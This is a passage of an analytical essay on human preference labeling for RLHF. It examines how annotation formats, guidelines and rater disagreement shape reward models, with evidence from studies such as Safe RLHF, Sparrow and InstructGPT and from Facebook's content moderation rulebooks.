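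The closest work with people is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Training algorithms rely on an assumption about how people turn their preferences into choices, such as the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers trained people to choose according to the assumption instead of improving it, and their choices came to fit it better. Changing only the question had a less consistent effect. The researchers wanted to change how people reported their preferences without changing the preferences. The result supports the instrument view because it suggests that a developer can teach raters a procedure for choosing. But the tasks involved sequences of decisions, not chat answers.

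Any experiment with chat answers would also have to allow for each rater's own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chat answers, choosing the one they would prefer to receive, and judged the same pairs again three days later. The instructions hadn't changed, but people chose the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If two raters had identical leanings and were each this inconsistent, they would also agree only 68% of the time. Low agreement under brief guidelines therefore doesn't always mean that raters hold different values. A rule such as "if in doubt, choose the shorter answer" could raise agreement considerably by settling near-ties, without overriding a considered opinion.

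Researchers could adapt the design of a study of news articles, *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), which randomly assigns people one of three concepts of a kind of bias, in either a short or a long version. The long version adds explanation and examples without changing the concept, so the design separates the effect of a guideline's length from the effect of its content, which Röttger's experiment did not. For chat answers, one group of raters could read "avoid harmful advice", another could read the same principle with two pages of explanation, and a third could read a different principle. If the developer's staff labeled the same pairs of answers beforehand, the experiment would show whether more text brings raters closer to the developer or only to one another.

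## How the form of the task widens or narrows a rater's room

A developer can control what raters decide by writing longer guidelines or by changing the question. A rater who picks the better of two answers has to weigh everything in them at once, but ticking a box marked "suggests a drug" takes very little judgment. The table below starts with the formats that leave most to the rater. Written corrections come last because they don't fit this order. The rater works with only one answer but can change it in any way.

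| Format | The rater decides | The developer decides | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall choice | What matters, how much, and which answer wins | Which answers to compare | The reasons, and the size of the difference |
| Ranking | The same, for a larger set | Which answers go into the set | The reasons, and the size of each gap |
| Score on a scale | How good each answer is, and what a 5 means | The scale, and how to turn scores into preferences | The reasons, and whether two raters mean the same by a 5 |
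| Separate scores per quality | How good each answer is in each respect | Which qualities count, and how much | How the rater would trade one quality for another |
| Yes or no on a named rule | Whether the answer breaks the rule | The rules, and what follows from breaking one | How serious the breach is, and faults that no rule covers |
| Rubric checklist | Whether the answer meets each item | The items and their points, or who writes them | Merits and faults that aren't on the list |
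| Written correction | What to change, and the new wording | Which answers to send out, and how to train on the result | Which of the changes mattered, and why |

### Choosing, ranking and scoring

A ranking gives the rater the same freedom as an overall choice, except that it cannot record circular preferences. A rater who compares answers two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Scores seem more precise than choices because they also show how much better one answer is than another. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two methods lead to the same preferences, using 500 pairs of answers from a small chat model. Thirteen people on Mechanical Turk scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose the better answer in each pair or marked them "equal". Both groups were advised to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness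 and also use their own judgment.

The researchers combined three people's verdicts on each item and converted the scores into preferences, so an answer scored 5 beat one scored 4. These preferences matched the direct choices between answers for only 40.6% of the pairs.

The paper reports this as disagreement in about 60% of cases, which makes the formats sound more opposed than they were. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2%. That is still a lot, since it is about a third of the 41.5% of pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

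Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so some of the disagreement must come from the people rather than the format. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often a fourth person's choices matched the combined choices of three others. They matched 62.7% of the time, counting a half match when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, scores and choices matched about 63% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%). People using different formats therefore disagreed about as much as people using the same one. The format probably still had some effect, because the combined verdicts of two groups of three should match more often than one person matches a group.

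The annotators' explanations suggest what that effect might be. In one case, people who saw two answers side by side preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who scored the answers separately marked the dense one down heavily, partly because they thought it hadn't followed the instructions. Something similar could happen with the ibuprofen pair. A rater who sees both answers will notice that only A names another painkiller, but a rater who sees B alone may not notice that this is missing.

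The format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to every test request, and people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The reward model trained on choices raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the one trained on scores raised it to 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead of choosing between them, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on scores. The first model's advantage of almost six points had disappeared, though the remaining difference of less than a point means little.

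The developer must also decide what to do with ties. In the experiment, the combined verdict on 30.9% of the pairs was "equal". Bansal and colleagues dropped these pairs before training their reward model on choices, because they held that it could not learn from them. But a reward model can learn from a tie if the developer counts it as half a vote for each answer, which pushes the two scores together in the Bradley–Terry model. If the developer drops the tie, the reward model will still give the two answers different scores, ranking one above the other when the raters' combined verdict did not.

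Other researchers don't allow ties. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, required three annotators to pick a winner in every pair. A rule like this produces usable data, but it also adds disagreement, because raters have to guess when two answers seem equally good.

### Splitting a verdict into parts

A rater who chooses between helpful and harmless answers overall must decide how much risk to accept for more help. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a project from Peking University, took that decision away from its crowdworkers. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it raised no concern in any of them. Then they ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

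The helpfulness and harmlessness labels can favor different answers. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, an answer with a well-organized plan is more helpful in this narrow sense, while a refusal is more harmless. The crowdworker records both judgments and doesn't have to say which answer the model should give.

Crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. When they labeled helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If either answer in a pair was equally likely to win, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33, so separate labels improved agreement but left plenty of disagreement. In spot checks of a tenth of the data, crowdworkers also agreed with the researchers more often when they used separate labels (at least 90% of the time) than when they gave a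 single one (below 80%).

The most likely explanation is that some of the original disagreement was about how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Two people can agree that ibuprofen answer A is more useful and B more cautious and still choose differently. Dai and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. Their crowdworkers also had trouble understanding the separation between helpfulness and harm in early consultations, and the researchers wrote two guides to explain it.

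### Asking about a named rule

When DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chat model that could search the web, its researchers divided the judgment further, into 23 short rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). A rater saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then judged whether it had.

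To find out whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters independently check each one against every harm rule and against one general rule, which forbade statements "that could be considered harmful". Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. Both figures exclude cases in which a rater was unsure.

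Specific labels were also better for training. A model trained to judge one rule at a time scored a rule-breaking conversation higher than one that broke no rules about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

Raters can report only the harms that someone has written a rule about. Among 566 conversations in which people probed the general rule, Glaese and colleagues found at least 19 with a harm that none of the specific rules covered, mostly misinformation or dangerous information. They had not claimed that their list was complete, and had drawn it up from the research literature, with help from an in-house lawyer on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. The specific rules therefore moved the decision about what counts as harm from the raters to the researchers and their lawyer.

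A yes-or-no question can also have a less obvious effect. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant found any of the three. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it and, if so, ticked the features that justified their answer. For each code, each group gave 20 judgments on each of 2,000 items.

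The people who only looked for features produced more violations under all four codes, although in theory the results should have been the same, because each code forbids exactly those features. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 37.8% of the meals, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly.

Part of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. A participant who wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time will find a violation in about 14% of innocent items. (Similarly, raters who wrongly ticked each of Safe RLHF's 14 categories 1% of the time would label 13% of harmless answers unsafe.) This can't be the whole explanation, because the people judging violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. The gap also remained in a further test where the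 researchers told people what the features were for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, so missing context doesn't explain it either.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small mistake, but saying that its owner has broken the rules could harm the owner. If they are right, a developer that asks only about features loses the raters' leniency in close cases, and may not notice. Models trained on the feature labels were also harsher, and they lost about as much accuracy in predicting people's verdicts as is lost by deleting half or more of the training data.

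Under Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority, a developer that asks raters whether an answer suggests a drug is collecting evidence about the answer. It can't then claim that the raters judged the answer unacceptable, because people asked directly whether it is acceptable may say that it is.

### Where the weighing goes

A developer can get A, B or no verdict from the same rater by changing the question, even if her opinion of both answers stays the same. Suppose she is judging the ibuprofen pair. If the developer asks which answer is better, she picks A. If it asks her to compare helpfulness and safety separately, she says A is more helpful and B is safer, so the pair has no winner yet. If it asks whether each answer suggests a drug, she says A does and B doesn't, so B wins under a rule against suggesting drugs.

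A chat model can give the worried son only one answer, so somebody still has to combine the separate labels. The simplest method that Dai and colleagues tried uses a fixed coefficient:

combined score = R − ν × C

An answer's overall score is R − νC, where R is one model's score for helpfulness, C is another model's score for harm, and ν sets how much harm counts. Suppose answer A has R = 2 and C = 0.5, and answer B has R = 1 and C = −0.5. With ν = 0.5, A scores 1.75 and B scores 1.25. With ν = 2, A scores 1 and B scores 2. The raters' labels are the same in both cases, so the researcher who chooses ν decides which answer the model learns to give. Dai and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 100, and found that high and low values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other.

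The researchers preferred a weight that adjusts itself during training, rising while the model's average harm score is above a limit and falling once the score is below it. They still influenced the weight by choosing the limit, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Raters had some influence over what those numbers meant, because the harm model learned to give positive scores to answers like those they had marked unsafe. Raters had no part in the decision to lower the limit.

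The limit also applies to the average harm score, not to each answer. Four very safe answers with scores of −2 and one dangerous answer with a score of 6 average −0.4, which meets a limit of 0. A rater who marked the dangerous answer unsafe therefore has no veto over it. In practice, the method cut the share of harmful answers to the test requests from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds. Dai and colleagues say an advantage of split labels is that they allow "a subjective adjustment in the training phase". This moves the subjective part of the judgment from the raters to the people training the model.

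Sparrow's training contained similar choices. The reward for following the rules was the plain average across all of them, so a threat counted exactly as much as a piece of financial advice. The researchers rescaled this reward and the reward for raters' overall preferences to a common range and added them together. When Sparrow later chose among several candidate answers, it used a different formula, which multiplied the rule scores and took the root:

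(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

Each s is the estimated probability that the answer follows one rule. If an answer certainly follows 22 of 23 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the last, the plain average is 0.96 and the root of the product is 0.82. One likely breach therefore lowers the score by about 4% under the first formula and 18% under the second. The raters expressed no view on which penalty was right.

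Raters' own priorities can also influence training through their overall preferences. Training did little to stop Sparrow from breaking its rule against medical advice when people tried to make it do so. Glaese and colleagues suspected several causes, including persuasive search results and a shortage of data. They also suspected that many of the raters who chose the best answers had never worked on the rules and may have rewarded answers that broke them. If so, those raters favored useful medical advice that the rule-writers wanted to prevent, and adding the preference and rule rewards together partly hid the conflict.

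Whoever writes a rubric decides how much each consideration counts before anyone judges an answer. In the invented ibuprofen example, the physician's rubric gave answer A eight points and answer B five. A second physician might deduct four points for recommending a painkiller without asking about liver disease, and then B would win five to four. The rater ticking the boxes cannot change these weights, however strongly they disagree. If the physicians are paid outsiders, the developer has moved the weighing to a different group of hired people, so anyone who thinks that such judgment gives raters a claim to be heard should consider rubric writers too.

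A model can also write the rubric. To test reward models, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 read a description of helpfulness or harmlessness and list five key features that a good answer to each request should have. GPT-4 then scored the answers against its own list. In a sample of pairs, it agreed with human annotators about three quarters of the time, which shows that its lists were reasonable, but people might not have written the same ones. Lists that people write in advance aren't necessarily better, since the general rubrics for long research reports performed near chance.

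### Raters who write

When a rater corrects an answer instead of grading it, she gives the developer her judgment in full detail and has more freedom than any checklist allows. A nurse could keep answer A, add a maximum dose of paracetamol, and insert a question about the father's liver. But a model trained on her version learns only that the new text is better than the old one, so the dose, the question and a comma she happened to move all count as part of the improvement. Her freedom is also limited because people who write for a dataset tend to copy the samples they have seen, as Parmar's crowdworkers did.

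A developer could also keep the ordinary label and ask raters for the reasons behind it, as Razeghi proposes. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tried a version of this with 30 crowdworkers and interviewed five of them afterwards. Participants rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. They then highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with a part of their background, such as gender or class, and wrote a short explanation.

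Some participants changed their minds. One woman called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that it required native English speakers and might exclude bilingual people who spoke the language perfectly. The explanations also revealed disagreements that a score would have hidden. The beauty advertisement promised readers "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One participant said the phrase made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it as an insult to her looks.

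Other participants wrote almost nothing, and one explanation was only the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues think these participants may have decided not to put more effort or emotion into the task, and several interviewees did describe guilt, painful memories or worries about privacy. The work was also slow, taking 32 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour comes to £2.40 for each text.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that writing down reasons improves judgments, or even that it changes them more often than a second reading would. The researchers asked people to connect their judgments with their identities, so it's not surprising that people did. No one trained a model on the results.

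A developer that wanted to use raters' reasons would have to interpret them first. One participant wrote that a beauty advertisement might make people on low incomes feel excluded, and added that gender norms push ideals of perfection. She tagged the passage with gender but not class. The researchers consider the tag a poor match for her reasoning, but she may have meant it, and someone at the developer would have to decide whether she did.

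## What disagreement between raters shows

Many studies report how often two raters chose the same answer, but few datasets record why they chose it. Low agreement is therefore consistent with both views. Supporters of the constituent view can take it as a sign that raters bring their own values to the work, while supporters of the instrument view can call it noise and recommend averaging it away. Raters also disagree when they make mistakes, when an item is hard, or when they have no opinion.

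### Agreement rates from 2019 to 2022

In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers from Scale AI pick the best of four texts, either the happiest continuation of a book passage or the best summary of a Reddit post. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked for the better of two summaries, which raises chance agreement to 50%. The figures from both projects, like those for InstructGPT and Anthropic's crowdworkers, are historical, since they come from models much weaker than today's.

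| Study | Task | Who is compared | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Best of four: continuations / summaries | Two researchers | 62% / 61% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | The same | Researcher and labeler | 38% / 46% (main text) or 44% / 38% (appendix) | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries from one model | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% |
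| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | The same | Two researchers | 73% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries the researchers had discussed | Two researchers | About 95% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries in the training data | Two labelers | 72% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | InstructGPT answers | Two screened contractors | 72.6% | About 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | InstructGPT answers | Two unscreened contractors | 77.3% | About 50% |
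| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Chat answers | Researcher and crowdworker | About 63% | About 50% |

The 2019 paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers, but its appendix gives the same figures as the rates at which labelers agreed with one another.

If raters pick each option equally often, the kappa formula makes agreement rates in the two OpenAI summary projects roughly comparable. The researchers' 61% agreement with one another in 2019 becomes 0.48 and their 73% in 2020 becomes 0.46, so they agreed about equally well both times. The labelers' agreement with researchers, however, rose from 0.17 or 0.28 (depending on which 2019 figure is right) to 0.54.

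Better guidelines may have helped, but OpenAI also made many other changes. Ziegler's team had suspected some labelers of using a shortcut, checking whether a summary copied sentences from the original. In the later project, Stiennon and colleagues showed new labelers which summary the researchers had chosen and why, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest performers. In their written instructions, they listed six qualities of a good summary but admitted that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Labelers were supposed to learn how to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

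The researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, which complicates the instrument view because it assumes that the developer has a single judgment for raters to carry out. If two researchers choose differently on 27% of pairs, a rater who matches them whenever they agree will still match each of them only 86.5% of the time on average. The researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, but the two agreement rates don't come from the same comparisons before and after discussion. Talking may have helped them find the better summary, or one of them may have given way.

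In the InstructGPT figures, the unscreened contractors agreed with one another more than the screened contractors did. OpenAI screened partly for sensitivity to different groups' preferences, which does not necessarily make people agree. The unscreened contractors may also have judged easier pairs.

### Agreement rates in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies report agreement between raters ranging from slightly above 50% to almost 90%, depending largely on the question. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students compare 300 pairs of chat answers in Chinese, with ties allowed. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) used three raters for each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations. Raters in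 *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and those in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) judged whether an answer broke one named rule.

| Study | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does this answer break the named rule? | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Jin and colleagues | Which answer is better, or is it a tie? | 77–80% | – |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Which report is better? | 71.4% | 0.43 |
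| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Which dementia-care reply is better? | – | 0.52 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive? | 56.0% | – |

The highest figure comes from only 90 comparisons, but it fits the earlier evidence that raters agree more when the question is narrow. Subject matter also affects agreement. The experts who compared research reports reached a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts.

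Expertise may also affect how much raters agree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chat models, two experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on a quality called "Soothe" and 0.40 on one called "Endorse". Pairs of laypeople scored only 0.27 and 0.08 on a related measure, the intraclass correlation. The measures and the sets of answers differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A real gap could mean that the laypeople were less careful, less knowledgeable or more varied in what they find comforting.

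### Five explanations for one disagreement

Suppose two raters compare the ibuprofen answers, and one picks A, which names a painkiller, while the other picks B. The second rater may have missed the line about paracetamol. Both may be guessing because neither knows whether paracetamol is safe with a blood thinner. One may prefer directness and the other a gentle tone. They may interpret "harmful advice" in the guidelines differently. Or the second rater may never have thought about whether a chat model should name drugs, and so might have picked A an hour later.

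All five would leave the same two labels in the dataset, but only differences in taste and in how people understand harm support the view that raters are constituents with a say. A pharmacist can settle the factual question, and a rater with no settled opinion hasn't made a considered judgment that the developer could respect.

Hard items account for some disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the most difficult comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. The same people applied the same criteria, so the items probably explain most of this gap. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people judged 100 pairs of grammar corrections. They reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs on which three AI judges had been unanimous and 38% of the pairs on which the AI judges had split.

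Carelessness is harder to measure. Stiennon's team left out labelers who agreed less with the researchers, but this did not improve the reward model. If these labelers had mostly been clicking at random, removing them should have helped, unless the smaller dataset canceled the benefit. The team also found that keeping labels the labeler felt unsure about worked better than discarding them.

### What researchers find in disputed pairs

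In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read pairs of answers that annotators had disagreed about and looked for the reasons. (This is a different team from the one that tested OpenAI's Model Spec.) They used two datasets: MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored the answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators preferred different answers, with at least one preference more than slight, in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, which is hard to explain as indecision between two equally good answers.

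The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, and a pair could have several. Length was the most common, appearing in 38% of the diverging MultiPref pairs they examined and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Format appeared in 20% and 32%, and taste in creative writing in 14% and 22%. The user's request was unclear in 20% and 22%. For example, when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, it introduced itself as a server in one answer and displayed a command line in the other.

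Disputes over values were less common. In MultiPref, 16% of the diverging pairs involved a refusal on safety grounds, such as declining to list acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. Another 20% involved two different ways of refusing or correcting the user. Neither type appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. Most of this disagreement therefore concerns how a chat model should write rather than what it should be willing to do.

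Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their method supports the claim about preferences better than the claim about errors. One of their ten categories, found in 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs, covers errors in the answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. No category covers annotators' inattention. If an annotator clicks the wrong button when one answer is almost seven times as long as the other, the disagreement will look like a difference in preferences about length.

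Three of the researchers checked one another's classifications and reached kappas of just under 0.6, so the categories are reasonably clear. But nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. A stronger test would have readers classify both disputed and undisputed pairs without knowing which were which. If they found large differences in length equally often in both groups, length would not explain the disputes.

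### Raters without a settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference. They start from a 1964 study of public opinion by the political scientist Philip Converse. When people answered the same question months apart, their answers on several issues were so weakly related that many of them probably had no opinion. Survey researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes.

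In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chat answers, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chat model's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real opinion that hadn't yet settled. No one can tell from the scores alone what a person was thinking, so this classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment.

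The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their differing scores. They began with 683 pairs of similar items, each pair rated by one person, and found inconsistent scores in 136. Only 65 of those pairs had identical answers, and a rater who scores different answers differently is doing the job properly.

The other dataset Ghafouri's team used was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Participants relied on their own values and judgment, without a detailed rulebook. Ghafouri's team picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a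 nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, but their appendix supports a smaller figure. They drew five raters at a time and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Of the 150 verdicts, 17 (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to include verdicts that changed when the more consistent raters were removed.

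"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. The researchers measured how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much they varied across requests chosen at random, not whether the person changed their answer to the same request. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written requests that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. A rater who gives 5 to a question about supporting a friend who self-harms and 95 to a request for methods could therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who gives both requests 90 because the topic alarms her would count as consistent. This might help explain why the "consistent" half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

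Removing a random half of the raters would also change some close verdicts, but the appendix doesn't report how many. The experiment therefore shows that the majority verdict can depend on which raters a developer keeps, but it doesn't show that the removed raters had no opinions.

The same data contain some evidence of real differences between people. Li's team found that participants who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. All the personal traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained about 27%. But a short list of traits is a crude measure of someone's values, so values may explain more of the variation than these traits do.

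### Two ways to reach 72%

In the training data for Stiennon's summaries, two labelers agreed 72% of the time. Simple arithmetic can test two explanations of this figure.

One possibility is that every comparison has a better summary by some shared standard, and each labeler misjudges it now and then, independently of the others. If q is the probability that a labeler is right, two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

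q² + (1 − q)² = 0.72, which gives q ≈ 0.83

A majority of three is right when at least two of them are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.92

A researcher as reliable as a labeler then matches the majority about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78).

The other possibility is that 44% of comparisons are so clear that everybody agrees, and people choose at random on the remaining 56%. Two labelers would still agree 72% of the time, because they would match on all the clear comparisons and half of the others (0.44 + 0.28). A majority of three random choices is also random, so asking more labelers wouldn't help, and the majority would still match a researcher 72% of the time.

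Stiennon and colleagues tried this on comparisons that enough labelers had judged. A single labeler matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three did so 77% of the time. This is close to the first prediction, so on many disputed comparisons labelers must have leaned toward the summary that researchers tended to prefer.

Some of the choices could still have been random. If labelers chose at random on 19% of comparisons and followed the shared standard 87% of the time on the rest, two of them would agree 72% of the time and a majority of three would match a researcher 77% of the time.

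The calculation also doesn't show that the labelers in the minority were wrong. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every comparison 83% of people prefer one summary and 17% prefer the other. The formulas and results are the same, with q now the share of people in the larger group. A majority vote matches the researcher more often because the researcher probably belongs to that group too. The 77% is therefore evidence of a shared tendency, but the labelers who lost the vote could have been careless or had different tastes.

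The figure also cannot show that the guidelines produced the tendency. People who had never read them might also prefer summaries that are clear and accurate. OpenAI had coached its labelers with its researchers' choices and kept the labelers who agreed with the researchers, which would produce a shared tendency even if the written instructions had been useless. Every labeler worked under the same conditions, so there was no comparison group like the one in Röttger's hate speech experiment.

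The same arithmetic casts doubt on the claim in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* that the experts' 71.4% agreement on research reports is a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. The claim is true if experts choose at random whenever a pair isn't clear. But if they share a tendency and each departs from it independently, a model that learned the tendency would match a single expert about 83% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed on the more persuasive argument only 56% of the time, yet a language model matched the majority 72% of the time.

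### Experiments that separate the causes

More agreement rates of the usual kind won't settle which explanation is right. A developer would have to change something and see which disagreements disappear. It could have the same raters judge the same pairs again after a few weeks, let them discuss a pair and then judge it again in private, or add a sentence to the guidelines that settles the point. The likely results differ by cause:

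| Cause of the disagreement | Same rater, weeks later | After discussion, judged again in private | After the guidelines settle the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Usually disappears | Disappears when somebody points it out | Little change |
| A hard item | Often changes | Shrinks if somebody knows the deciding fact | Little change, unless the rule supplies the fact |
| Different tastes | Stays | Mostly stays | Shrinks if raters put the rule above their taste |
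| Unclear guidelines | Stays, if each rater keeps to one reading | Shrinks, perhaps around the wrong reading | Shrinks |
| No settled opinion | Often changes | Moves toward the more persuasive person | Shrinks |

Repeat ratings are the cheapest of these. Stiennon's team already took 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, and a developer could send a few of those to the same person twice. But a single repetition misses many random choices. If two raters disagree on a pair because both are guessing, there is a 25% chance that both will repeat their first answer and appear to have firm opinions. Repetition also can't show whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because they interpret the criterion differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, raters will be perfectly consistent whether they always take "helpful" to mean "informative" or always take it to mean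 "supportive".

Discussion can bring out an overlooked sentence or a missing fact, but it can also make people conform, as Webber's interns may have done. Having raters judge again in private afterward reduces the pressure to agree. Having them write down what changed their minds also helps distinguish reasons like "I missed the warning" from ones like "she seemed very sure."

Changing the guidelines is the only one of the three that tests the developer's text directly. But a new rule can make raters agree more either by clearing up a misunderstanding or by overriding a preference. If the guidelines begin to favor shorter answers, raters who like long ones may comply without changing their minds.

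Suppose two raters disagree on 28 of 100 pairs. Twelve of the disagreements disappear when they judge the pairs again, and five more disappear after they talk and find a fact that one of them had missed. Adding a sentence to the guidelines resolves seven of the remaining 11. For those seven, the developer could ask each rater which answer the guidelines favor and which they would choose without the guidelines. If a rater's two replies differ, the new sentence has overruled that rater's preference, and if they match, it may only have cleared up a misunderstanding.

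## Content moderation: judgment under a detailed rulebook

Social media companies pay people, called content moderators, to judge whether users' posts break the company's rules. For almost two decades, these companies have been changing their guidelines and observing how the moderators' labels change, though without control groups. Facebook has had thousands of moderators working under a rulebook far longer than the instructions OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors. This makes Facebook a good place to check whether detailed rules and close supervision can turn hired people into instruments of a company's judgment.

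### From one page to 1,400

Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) draws on interviews with moderators and the staff who wrote the early rules. Charlotte Willner, who moderated posts at Facebook before late 2008, recalled that most of her training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". The written guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, without explaining why. Most moderators were recent graduates in California and most users were American college students, so a moderator's gut feeling was probably a fair guide to what users would dislike.

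That changed as Facebook grew abroad and began to outsource the work. Dave Willner, who wrote most of the first full rulebook in 2009, thought that 40 college students told to delete racist speech would not agree on what was racist. His draft of about 15,000 words replaced value judgments with features that anyone could see. He explained to Klonick that you can't tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, so you have to tell them to "delete photos with orange hats in them". Sasha Rosse, who helped train the first team in Hyderabad, wanted instructions clear enough to teach the job to someone who had never seen anything outside a village in the Amazon. Both managers wanted moderators to be instruments that applied the company's rules without relying on their own values.

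Klonick describes the change as a move from standards to rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. A standard lets people consider the particular case, but the result depends on who decides. A rule is easier to enforce and gives more uniform results, but it catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. In 2012 a moderator leaked manuals from the contractor oDesk that contained oDesk's approximation of Facebook's rules. The manuals allowed pictures of crushed heads "as long as no insides are showing". Two moderators can usually agree on whether insides are visible, although that is a poor measure of how disturbing a picture is.

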